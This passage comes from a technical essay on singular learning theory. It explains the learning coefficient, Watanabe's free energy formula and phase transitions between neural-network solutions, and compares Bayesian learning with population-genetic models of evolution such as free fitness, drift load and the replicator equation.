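From the first row to the last, the bowl's volume falls by a factor of 10,000, and the cross's by only about 42. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. The two-parameter bowl requires one bit per halving, while w² requires half a bit.

For more complicated functions, Watanabe uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that guarantees new coordinates u_1, …, u_d in which K is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j). The prior, multiplied by the volume factor from the change of coordinates, behaves like a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Each coordinate has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. If the new coordinates come in several patches, λ is the smallest ratio across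 all of them.

The function a²b² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so both ratios are 1/2. The bowl, a² + b², needs new coordinates. Setting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|. For u, both k and h are 1, so the ratio is 1. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a²b⁴, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4.

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few kinds of model. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input, under assumptions that typical solutions satisfy. Such a network with 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 5 outputs has 60 weights, so counting parameters would give a λ of 30. The formula gives 28 because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the output, and each such rescaling lowers λ by 0.5. With 100 hidden units,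 the network has 1,500 weights, but λ is only 137.5 because the functions it can compute have 275 degrees of freedom. For most other networks, researchers can't calculate λ exactly, so they estimate it by sampling weights near a trained solution.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not alter λ. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that such a change multiplies volumes near a solution by a factor between two positive constants, which affects c but not the exponent. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the corresponding result for analytic changes of coordinates. Curvature-based measures of flatness generally do depend on the coordinates, so rescaling the weights can make the same function look flatter or sharper.

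### From volume to free energy

Suppose first that the training loss equals the expected loss at every setting. Relative to the best setting, a setting with excess loss K then has the weight e^(−nK). This is close to 1 if K is far below 1/n and close to 0 if K is far above it, so the total weight is roughly V(1/n). The exact relation is

∫ e^(−nK(w)) ρ(w) dw = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds

When the volume law replaces V on the right, the leading term is a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm, and adding back the loss of the best setting, gives Watanabe's formula:

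F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The last term is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. At n = 10,000, direct integration gives a penalty beyond the loss term of 4.7 for w², 3.0 for a²b² and 9.5 for a² + b². Although a²b² has one more parameter than w², its penalty is lower because its multiplicity is higher.

On real data, the training loss differs from the expected loss by chance. Watanabe writes n times the excess training loss as nK − √(nK) ξ, where ξ is a random quantity of moderate size. The parameter settings that matter have K near 1/n, where both terms are of order one, so chance affects only the bounded remainder.

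The same coefficient, λ, also determines how well Bayesian predictions generalize. The expected loss on the next example is the average increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n per example, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about λ/n. With λ = 10 and 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.01. This holds only for new examples from the same source as the training data.

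### The regular case and the origin of the theory

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n. The posterior's width shrinks as 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2). The Bayesian information criterion adds this penalty to the total training loss of the best-fitting parameters. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), the criterion differs from the free energy of a regular model by a random amount that does not grow with n. A version for singular models replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ.

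More detailed formulas for regular models add half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a singular model, this determinant is zero at the best settings, so its logarithm is undefined. Lau and colleagues accept that the approach can be repaired in mild cases, such as a valley of constant width, where one can treat the directions along and across the valley separately. This separation fails at a crossing like that of a²b².

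The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian anticipated much of this picture in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions* (1997). He wrote the posterior probability of a family of models as a sum over states at temperature 1/N, where N is the number of data points. For regular families, this gave the (d/2) log N penalty and a series of smaller corrections. He only sketched a treatment of families with flat directions, but predicted that some systems would switch abruptly from simpler to more accurate solutions as N grew.

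Balasubramanian used Jeffreys' prior, which gives equal weight to all the distributions that data can tell apart, however many parameter settings produce each one. Watanabe points out that this prior is zero at singularities, and that λ is then at least d/2. Solutions with many equivalent parameter settings therefore have an advantage only if the prior is spread over parameters rather than over the functions they compute.

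Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient into statistics in papers from 1999 onward, according to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019). Algebraic geometers call the same number the real log canonical threshold. Watanabe set out the general theory, including the free energy formula, in his book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009).

### Conditions for the formula

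The theory assumes that the log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other, f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w), is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. These units have a kink at zero, where they are not analytic, but averaging over inputs can smooth the kink out. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small ReLU network whose expected loss is analytic at many of the important solutions but not all of them. The parameters must also lie in a bounded, closed set, and the standard form of the result requires the prior to be positive near the best settings.

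The other main condition is relatively finite variance. It requires a constant c₀ such that, for every setting w, the average of f² over the data source is at most c₀K(w). Settings with zero excess loss then have f = 0, so all the best settings make the same predictions. The condition holds if the model is regular or if some setting reproduces the data source exactly. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

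When two solutions have the same expected loss but make different predictions, chance differences in their training losses can outweigh a difference in λ. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model can only give heads a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The settings 0.7 and 0.3 have the same expected loss. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and each surplus toss changes the log odds between the two settings by 0.85. Chance alone thus changes the log odds by about 85, whereas a difference of 1 in λ changes them by 9.2. Two solutions that make identical predictions on the training examples have no such chance differences, because their training losses are equal in every sample.

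Watanabe's formula also assumes independent examples and a negative log-likelihood loss. Reinforcement learning, in which a program's actions influence the data it receives, needs an extension of the theory.

### Competition between solutions

The formula also applies to regions of parameter space. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a solution by applying the volume law to a small ball around it in which no setting has a lower loss than the solution. The free energy of the ball follows the same formula, with the loss, λ and m of that solution. The size of the ball and the prior density within it affect only the constant term.

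The proof requires that no equally good setting in the ball have a lower coefficient. In the example a²b⁴, the best settings form two lines. Away from the crossing, the LLC is 1/4 on b = 0 and 1/2 on a = 0. If a ball contains parts of both lines, 1/4 determines its free energy, because the settings near b = 0 have far more volume. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) shows that the coefficient of the whole parameter space is the minimum of the local ones.

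Now let region A contain a simpler solution, with a lower LLC, and region B a solution that fits better. Write δL for the amount by which the loss of A exceeds that of B, and δλ for the amount by which the LLC of B exceeds that of A. Wang and Murfet give the log odds of two such regions. Without the smaller terms, the log odds of A against B are

δλ log n − n δL

The simpler solution leads as long as this is positive. The lead ends at the critical sample size n*, where

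n* / log n* = δλ / δL

If δλ is 10 and δL is 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. A loss difference of 0.01 means that, on a geometric average, B gives the correct answers a probability about 1% higher. The equation has a second solution just above n = 1, but the formula holds only for large n and does not apply there.

| n | δλ log n | n δL | Log odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
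| 100 | 46.1 | 1 | 45.1 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10 | 59.1 |
| 8,000 | 89.9 | 80 | 9.9 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 100 | −7.9 |
| 20,000 | 99.0 | 200 | −101.0 |

The simpler solution's lead grows until n = 1,000 and then shrinks, because n δL rises at a constant rate while log n rises more and more slowly. The preference switches abruptly, from odds of about 19,000 to 1 for A at 8,000 examples to 2,700 to 1 for B at 10,000. Halving δL to 0.005 raises the critical size to about 19,800.

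These values of n* are approximate because the calculation omits the constants. For example, if A had a hundredth of the assumed prior weight, the switch would come about 500 examples earlier. Sampling noise also moves the switch, typically by about 1,500 examples in either direction if B matches the data source exactly and A's predictions differ from it only slightly.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. The weights for each input form an arrow in the plane, and the tips of the arrows form a regular pentagon in one solution and a regular hexagon in another. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, two weights and a bias. According to the free energy formula,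 the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten data sets for each value of n, they observed the switch between n = 600 and n = 700.

This is good evidence that a formula for large n can work at moderate n, but it comes from a very small network. Chen and colleagues point out that theory alone may not be enough to determine whether the formula is accurate at a given sample size. They also advise against giving much weight to the agreement at 400 examples or fewer, where their method of sorting the samples into polygons became uncertain.

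Switches of this kind do not occur in regular models. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the posterior of a regular model has a single Gaussian peak that narrows steadily as data accumulate, while the posterior of a singular model can jump from one region to another. Here n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. Cullen and colleagues stress this distinction because a network trained on a fixed data set can also change abruptly, and the formula does not predict when.

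If the two solutions have equal loss, there is no critical sample size. The odds in favor of the simpler one grow as n^δλ, apart from a constant factor and powers of log n. With δλ = 1/2, n^δλ is 100 at 10,000 examples and 1,000 at a million. The odds stay constant, as in the earlier example of two regions, only if every setting in both regions fits equally well. Around a typical solution, most settings fit slightly worse than the best. Additional data rule out more of these settings, and the remaining volume shrinks faster where λ is higher.

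### The learning coefficient and program length

Computer scientists often measure the simplicity of data by the length of the programs that produce it. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this measure to λ through the Solomonoff distribution, M. When a universal computer (a machine that can run any program) is fed random bits, M(z) is the probability that its output begins with the string z. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to this probability, so strings with short programs are the most probable.

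Troiani and Murfet construct a program that imitates Bayesian learning for a given model. It uses random bits to choose a small cube of parameter space, with probability equal to the cube's share of the prior, then generates data using the parameter setting at the cube's center. Before each new data point, it narrows the cube if necessary, so that replacing any setting in the cube with the center changes the log probability of the t-th data point by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however many data points there are. The probability that the program produces any given data set is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's probability.

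This program is one of those that contribute to M. For data Xⁿ that satisfy Watanabe's conditions, it follows that

−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The left side is the length, in natural-logarithm units, of an ideal code for the data. The bounded term includes the length of the program, which depends on the model but not on n or the data. If λ is 10, the λ log n term is about 133 bits for 10,000 examples. The construction builds on a code by Urdshals and colleagues (2025), which first describes a distribution from the model and then describes the data. When the model can reproduce the source, the excess length of that code has the same λ log n and log log n terms.

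The theorem applies to computable models with finitely many possible outcomes per data point, each with a probability above some positive minimum. It gives only an upper bound. A much shorter program might describe the same data, so a high λ does not imply that the data are complex. The theorem also does not show that, of two solutions in one network, the one with the lower λ has the shorter program.

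Lau and colleagues give an example in which the function with the longer program has the smaller learning coefficient. Their model has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has a very short program, and the table has a long one. But near w = 0, where the model computes the table, the output hardly depends on w, so the table has a learning coefficient of 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the identity. The coefficient measures how precisely one must set the parameters of a particular model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the parameters of a real network define an algorithm rather than mix two ready-made functions. They suggest that λ might depend less on the choice of model in neural networks, but leave the question open.

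## Theory: where the two formulas match and where they differ

Both theories build the probability of an underlying state from two factors. One is a base distribution, the probability the state would have if all states were equally good. The other factor falls exponentially with the state's cost:

probability of a state = base probability × e^(−strength × cost) / Z

In the weak-mutation regime, genotype i has stationary probability m_i e^(νF_i)/Z. The base distribution is the neutral distribution m_i, the cost is minus log fitness, and the strength is ν. In Bayesian learning, the posterior density at a parameter setting w is ρ(w) e^(−nL_n(w))/Z. The base distribution is the prior, the cost is the loss, and the strength is the number of examples, n.

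| Role in the formula | Evolving population | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying state | Genotype | Parameter setting |
| Outcome | Phenotype | Region around a solution |
| Base distribution | Neutral distribution, m_i | Prior, ρ(w) |
| Cost | Minus log fitness, −F | Loss, L_n |
| Strength | ν, proportional to population size | n, the number of examples |
| Quantity of states behind an outcome | Number of genotypes, Ω | Volume of near-optimal settings, V(1/n) |
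| Lowest for the most probable outcome | −νΦ = −νF − ln Ω | F_n ≈ nL_n − log V(1/n) |

The last row contains −νΦ rather than −Φ because free fitness includes a division by ν, while Watanabe's free energy has no division by n. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) divides by the number of examples, so its free energy corresponds directly to −Φ. LaMont and Wiggins match sample size to inverse temperature. A small sample leaves many parameter settings plausible, just as a high temperature leaves many physical states probable.

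Log fitness and negative loss match less closely than they appear to in the table. A genotype's log fitness is fixed in a constant environment, but the training loss of a parameter setting varies by chance from one data set to another. LaMont and Wiggins compare the data to irregularities frozen into a physical material, and the weak-mutation formula contains nothing that corresponds to such irregularities.

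ν and n also differ in how they change. A population's ν stays about the same as long as its size does, whereas n rises with every new example. If a population does grow, it needs many substitutions to approach its new stationary distribution. The posterior for n examples follows from Bayes' rule alone, whatever happened on the way there.

### Fixed counts and shrinking volumes

The main difference between the theories concerns the number of states. A phenotype with Ω equally fit genotypes has the total weight Ω e^(νF). Minus the logarithm of this weight can stand next to Watanabe's formula, without its small log log n term:

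phenotype: −νF − ln Ω

solution: nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + constant

The first terms of the two formulas correspond. But the formula for a phenotype has no log ν term, so the phenotype's learning coefficient is zero and its sequence entropy belongs to the constant term.

The volume law leads to the same conclusion. All Ω genotypes have log fitness within ε of the phenotype's best, however small ε is, so the number of such genotypes is proportional to ε^0. In a typical neural network, the parameter settings with exactly the lowest loss form a point, a curve or a surface, which has no volume. The volume comes from the slightly worse settings around them, which additional data gradually rule out.

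Two equally fit phenotypes with 1,000,000 and 1,000 genotypes therefore have odds of 1,000 to 1 at any population size. A comparable pair of solutions is two valleys in a single parameter w, which is uniform between −1 and 1. Their excess losses are w⁴ and w², so their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. Integrating the weights over w gives odds of about 1.02 n^(1/4) in favor of the wider valley, w⁴, which start near 1 and grow without limit as n increases.

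The difference also affects the point at which a better but rarer outcome takes over. For two phenotypes, the critical ν is the difference in sequence entropy divided by the difference in log fitness. In the earlier example of A and B, it was 6.9/0.00995, or 694. Doubling the difference in log fitness would halve it exactly. For two solutions, the simpler one's advantage grows with sample size, as δλ log n. In the earlier example with δλ = 10, doubling the loss difference from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the critical sample size from about 9,100 to about 4,170, slightly less than half.

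Both kinds of behavior can occur in either field. If a network's output is a yes-or-no decision and the loss is the number of wrong decisions, a block of parameter space can have exactly the same loss throughout. For example, a classifier that outputs "yes" whenever wx is positive behaves identically for every positive w. Such a block has a fixed volume, so the odds between two equally accurate blocks stay constant, as they do for genotype counts. Conversely, the genotypes of a real phenotype may differ slightly in fitness, and their number acts as a fixed count only while those differences are much smaller than 1/ν.

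### Limited numerical precision

Computers store each parameter with a limited number of digits, so a real network has a finite number of possible settings. Strictly speaking, its learning coefficient is therefore zero in the limit of infinite data. Whether this matters depends on how much data there is.

LaMont and Wiggins analyze a normal distribution with a known variance of 15 and an unknown mean that must be a whole number. They use what they call the learning capacity, which measures how fast predictions improve as the sample grows and equals λ when the excess loss is λ/n. With few observations, the uncertainty about the mean is much wider than the gap between whole numbers, and the capacity is 1/2 per dimension, as for a continuous parameter. The uncertainty equals the gap at 15 observations. Well beyond that, the posterior concentrates on one whole number and the capacity falls to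 zero. Physicists call the same effect freeze-out, in which a cold system lacks the energy to reach its first excited state.

The two valleys show what freeze-out does to the odds. In the last column below, w can take only multiples of 0.01.

| ν or n | Phenotypes with 1,000,000 and 1,000 genotypes | Valleys w⁴ and w², continuous w | Valleys w⁴ and w², w in steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
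| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 102 | 1.7 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 323 | 1.0 |

Up to 10,000 examples, the steps make no visible difference. By a million, w = 0 is the only setting in the narrow valley with appreciable weight, while the wide valley still has several. Eventually the wide valley also has only one, and the odds return to 1, the ratio of the numbers of exactly optimal settings. Limited precision thus turns the continuous case into the genotype case, but only after a range of n in which the learning coefficient describes the odds well.

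For a valley of the form (w − 1)², the change happens when 1/√n falls to about the spacing between stored numbers near 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic that spacing is about 0.00000012, so the change happens at about 7 × 10^13 examples. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the spacing is 0.0078, so it happens at about 16,000 examples. Low precision could therefore matter in stiff directions of the loss, where moving the parameters slightly affects the loss a lot.

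A network with many redundant parameters can tolerate a coarser grid. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates the necessary precision by requiring that a grid cell have no more volume than the set of parameter settings with excess loss below ε. This gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter. If ε is one in a million, a regular model needs about 10 bits per parameter, and a model whose λ is a tenth of its parameter count needs about 2. The argument is informal because it compares the volumes of the two regions but ignores their shapes.

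Urdshals and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision needed to stay below this limit rose linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient (R² = 0.98). This supports the link between volume and necessary precision. However, the linear fits left out some stages of training, and the tolerance was large, since a rise of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next word or word fragment by about 39%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the far smaller losses at which freeze-out would occur.

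### A learning coefficient for evolving traits

Evolution has a positive learning coefficient when traits vary continuously. Suppose an organism has d traits and log fitness −r^Q, where r is the distance from the best combination of traits and Q sets how sharply fitness declines. Mutation alone would spread the population evenly over the space of traits.

The combinations with a log-fitness deficit below ε fill a ball of radius ε^(1/Q). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/Q), so λ = d/Q. Selection multiplies the density of combinations with deficit x by e^(−νx), which gives a stationary distribution proportional to

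x^(λ−1) e^(−νx)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/ν. The mean deficit is therefore

d/(Qν) = λ/ν

as long as the traits can vary widely enough that their limits do not matter. With ten traits, Q = 2 and ν = 1,000, the population's log fitness is on average 0.005 below the optimum.

The result has the same form as the excess loss λ/n in Bayesian learning. For Q = 2, each trait adds 1/(2ν) to the deficit, and each parameter of a regular model adds 1/(2n) to the expected loss. LaMont and Wiggins trace the 1/(2n) to the equipartition theorem of physics, under which each independent direction has an average energy of k_BT/2 if the energy rises with the square of the displacement in that direction.

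The formula also suggests measuring λ by multiplying the mean deficit by the strength. For neural networks, researchers sample parameter settings near a trained solution, average their excess loss and multiply by the strength used in the sampling. In a population, the corresponding measurement is the drift load, the loss of fitness caused by genetic drift.

In *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* (2007), Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues used drift load in this way without referring to learning theory. To measure an organism's complexity without counting genes or cell types, they used n_e, the number of genetically independent traits that affect fitness. A trait under no selection does not count, and two traits that no mutation can change separately count as one.

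Their model is Fisher's geometric model, which represents an organism as a point in a space of traits with a single optimum. They worked with average fitness, not average log fitness. For haploids, the stationary distribution gives an average fitness, relative to the best possible, of

(1 − 1/(2N_e − 1))^(n_e/Q)

The exponent n_e/Q is the learning coefficient. A higher value makes a small population lose much more fitness:

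| Effective population size | Relative fitness if λ = 10 | Relative fitness if λ = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Tenaillon and colleagues fitted this model to two viruses. They grew ΦX174, which infects *E. coli*, for 450 generations and used a chemical to raise its mutation rate. This gave 21 measurements of fitness, at effective population sizes from 15 to 1,250. For vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), they used published results from 24 populations with effective sizes of 4, 10 and 60.

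They estimated n_e/Q at 45 for ΦX174 (95% confidence interval 42 to 49) and 10 for VSV (8 to 12). Neither virus showed a clear departure from Q = 1, so they read these values as about 45 and 10 traits. Drift load determines only the ratio, so with Q = 2 the same data would imply 90 and 20 traits. ΦX174 has the higher value and more genes (11 against 5), although its genome is about half as long (5,386 bases against 11,161). Likewise, a larger network does not necessarily have a higher learning coefficient.

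The exponent also shares some mathematical properties with λ. It does not change if fitness declines more steeply by a constant factor, or faster along some traits than others. If the traits fall into groups and no single mutation affects more than one group, the groups' exponents add up, as learning coefficients do when each group of parameters contributes its own term to the loss.

The estimates are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. The formula assumes rare mutations, but the treated ΦX174 had about 0.1 mutations per genome per generation, so a population of 1,250 would gain about 125 new mutations every generation. It is some reassurance that Tenaillon and colleagues found good agreement between the formula and simulated populations of up to 100 individuals. The VSV populations evolved for only about 40 generations, so some may not have reached their long-run fitness. Another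 method, based on how strongly individual mutations affect fitness, had given only 1.07 traits for VSV and 0.21 for *E. coli*. Tenaillon and colleagues dispute that method, partly because estimates of the average effect of a VSV mutation had ranged from 0.2% to 14%. The values 45 and 10 are therefore best read as fitted exponents.

### Additive landscapes

Real genomes consist of separate letters, so a continuous trait is an approximation. Kinney shows how near-optimal sequences behave when each position contributes its own amount to fitness. In the simplest case each position has two possible letters, and the worse letter lowers log fitness by a gap Δ. The worse letter then appears with probability 1/(1 + e^(νΔ)), so the position's expected deficit is

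Δ / (1 + e^(νΔ))

A position with a gap far above 1/ν nearly always has the better letter and contributes almost nothing. Most of the deficit comes from positions with gaps up to a few times 1/ν, and each of these contributes an amount of order 1/ν. Kinney calls the distribution of gaps regular if its density at zero, p(0), is positive and finite. The share of positions with such small gaps is then also proportional to 1/ν, so the average deficit per position falls as 1/ν². Kinney's calculation gives

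ε = π² p(0) / (12ν²)

For example, let 1,000 positions have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The table compares their total deficit with that of a set of continuous traits that has the same deficit at ν = 100.

| ν | Deficit, additive sequence | ν × deficit, additive sequence | Deficit, continuous traits with λ = 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 82 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.0082 | 8.2 | 0.082 |
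| 10,000 | 0.000082 | 0.82 | 0.0082 |

ν times the deficit can be read as an effective learning coefficient. It is constant for the continuous traits but falls as 1/ν for the sequence, because positions freeze one after another as the population grows. At ν = 10,000, only about one gap in the whole sequence is below 1/ν. At larger ν, the smooth formula fails and the deficit falls exponentially.

The cause is how the gaps are distributed, not just the use of separate letters. Suppose instead that the gaps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, halving at each position. Each position then supplies one binary digit of the total deficit, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 without selection. Under selection its mean is about 1/ν, as for a continuous quantity with λ = 1. With k positions this holds until ν approaches 2^k, when even the position with the smallest gap freezes. A computer also stores numbers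 in binary, so a parameter of limited precision has the same structure. Its λ is roughly constant over a wide range of n because the effects of its digits range from large to very small.

Near the peak, Kinney's result makes the logarithm of the number of sequences a power law. For L positions,

(1/L) log(number of sequences) ≈ A + B ε^α

With two letters and a regular distribution of gaps, A = 0 and α = 1/2. In the volume law, by contrast, the logarithm of the volume changes as λ log ε. If the density of small gaps is proportional to Δ^γ, then α = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) and the average deficit falls as 1/ν^(2+γ). A surplus of small gaps makes γ negative, which brings the deficit closer to the 1/ν law of continuous traits. Kinney shows that the exponent stays the same with more than two letters if Δ is the gap between the best and second-best letter.

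Kinney tested the power law on additive models of two experimental data sets. One model predicts the activity of the lac promoter, the 75-base control sequence from *E. coli*. The other predicts how strongly variants of GB1, a protein segment, bind to an antibody when any of 55 amino acids changes. The fitted α was about 0.40 for both models. Two simulated landscapes with independent random effects gave 0.53, close to the theoretical 0.5. If the gaps follow a power law, an α of 0.40 means that γ is −1/3 and the deficit falls as 1/ν^1.67, which is between the two cases in the table. The constant A allows for positions where several letters are equally good, which contribute a fixed number of sequences, just as equally fit genotypes do.

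Across the four landscapes, the power law described the counts better than a bell curve over the top 26% to 34% of the range between average and maximum fitness. Kinney computed the counts from the additive models, so the test shows that the formula describes such models well but does not show how many real sequences lie near the peak. Neither model predicts reproductive success directly. Kinney notes that the effect of specific interactions between positions has not been explored.

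### The replicator equation as Bayes' rule

Several other theories connect evolution with learning, often in similar words, but match different quantities. The best known starts from the replicator equation, which describes selection in an infinite population without mutation. If a share x_i of the population has type i, with fitness f_i, its share in the next generation is

x_i′ = x_i f_i / (average fitness)

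Bayes' rule has the same form. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the present shares to the prior, fitness to the likelihood, average fitness to the total probability of the evidence, and the new shares to the posterior. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found the same correspondence independently. In continuous time, the logarithm of a type's share changes at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the average fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses this to interpret the replicator equation as continuous Bayesian updating.

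After t generations of constant fitness, the share of type i is proportional to x_i(0) e^(tF_i). The base distribution is the starting population, and the strength is time instead of population size. In the example of A and B, 694 generations of selection would raise the ratio of A to B about a thousandfold, because 1.01^694 is about 1,000. In the free fitness formula, 694 is the value of ν at which the two phenotypes are equally likely after unlimited time. Without drift or mutation, equally fit types keep their starting shares, so the number of genotypes matters only if the starting population reflects it.

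Harper points out that Bayes' rule is a special case of the replicator equation in which the fitness of a type, which corresponds to the likelihood of a hypothesis, does not depend on how common the other types are. Harper also proves that the relative entropy between an evolutionarily stable population and the current one falls over time near the stable state. This resembles Iwasa's theorem, but Harper's result is about the mix of types in one infinite population, while Iwasa's is about the probabilities of the states a finite population could be in.

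Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that the analogy between evolution and Bayesian updating is limited, since many processes of proportional growth obey the replicator equation without being a form of inference. Shalizi concluded only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not that evolution is Bayesian. The analogy also leaves out drift and neutral evolution. Iacovacci prefers to compare each mutation to an experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring is the treated subject.

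The analogy can include mutation if the hidden truth may change between observations. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) shows that the population's shares then equal the predictions of a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking a changing state from indirect evidence. One round of selection and mutation corresponds to a Bayesian update followed by a forecast. This version still describes an infinite population, so it has no counterpart to ν.

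### Evolution with recombination as sampling

The Metropolis algorithm is a standard method for sampling from a distribution. It proposes random changes, accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that lowers the score with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. De Vladar and Barton compare it to selection because, when detailed balance holds, both produce a neutral distribution multiplied by a measure of quality.

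Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins (2023), in *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure*, constructed a model of evolution for which the correspondence with Bayesian sampling is exact. A population has N genomes, each with two possible variants at every position. Fitter genomes live longer. When one dies, a new genome replaces it, and each of its positions either copies a randomly chosen survivor or mutates. The stationary probability of a whole population is then

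(breeding factor) × (product of the fitnesses of all N genomes) / Z

The breeding factor takes the place of the prior, and the product that of the likelihood. If mutation is very rare, nearly all the genomes are identical, so the product becomes f^N and the result has the form of the weak-mutation formula with ν = N. At higher mutation rates, the model also covers populations in which many variants coexist.

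This exactness depends on unusual assumptions. A new genome can inherit from the entire population instead of two parents, so its positions are independent of one another given the survivors. Fitness affects how long a genome lives but not how often others copy it. The breeding factor depends on population size and mutation rate, so adding individuals changes both factors of the formula, whereas adding examples in Bayesian learning leaves the prior unchanged.

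### Broader theories of evolution as learning

In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues propose a correspondence between thermodynamics, machine learning and evolution. Genotypes correspond to a network's adjustable parameters, and minus log fitness corresponds to the loss, up to a constant factor. But effective population size corresponds to the number of neurons, not to the number of examples. Their entropy also differs from sequence entropy because it measures uncertainty about the environment.

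For rare mutations, they give a genotype q the probability

p(q) ∝ e^(−βN_eF(q))

where F(q) is a free energy that averages over states of the environment. They keep the inverse temperature β separate from population size because other sources of randomness, such as extra mutations under stress, can also affect evolution. This is a reasonable caution about reading ν as population size alone. In a constant environment, though, only the product of β and N_e affects the distribution, so the separation changes nothing. Methods that estimate the learning coefficient also multiply n by an adjustable β.

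Vanchurin and colleagues say that their relation between loss and fitness holds only if mutations do not interact. The weak-mutation formula does not have this restriction, since it allows any fitness function. Vanchurin and colleagues also extend the theory to the origin of life, using a specific loss function chosen for illustration. They say a realistic one would require detailed analysis of biological data.

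The neuroscientist Karl Friston's variational free energy concerns beliefs. If q is an approximate belief about the hidden causes of an observation, its variational free energy is

−ln(probability of the observation) + D

where D is the relative entropy between q and the exact posterior. The lowest possible value is the Bayesian free energy of the whole model, and q reaches it when it equals the posterior. Iwasa's free fitness has the same form. Multiplied by −ν, it equals −ln Z plus the relative entropy between the present and stationary distributions.

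Iwasa's distribution describes which genotype a population has, whereas Friston's usually describes what an organism's internal states imply about its surroundings. Some of Friston's later work treats a genotype as a model of the environment and natural selection as a comparison of such models. This scheme doesn't specify how many genotypes produce each phenotype or the value of ν, so it cannot by itself predict when a phenotype produced by many genotypes will be more probable than a fitter one.

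In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) applies recent findings about neural networks to biology. Very large networks often perform better than smaller ones on new inputs, even when they have far more parameters than they need to fit the training data. One explanation is that simple solutions occupy larger regions of parameter space, so learning is more likely to find them. Frank treats the connections in a gene regulatory network as parameters, past environments as training data, and new environments as test data. More complex regulatory networks should then produce responses that work in a wider range of conditions. Frank predicts that yeast generalize better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than single cells, and old regulatory circuits better than recent ones.

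Frank makes these predictions in words and presents no new data to test them. The volume argument compares solutions within one network, so the claim about larger networks needs further support, which Frank takes from theories of how extra parameters separate real patterns from noise. The predictions don't involve population size, although in free fitness it determines how much the number of genotypes matters.

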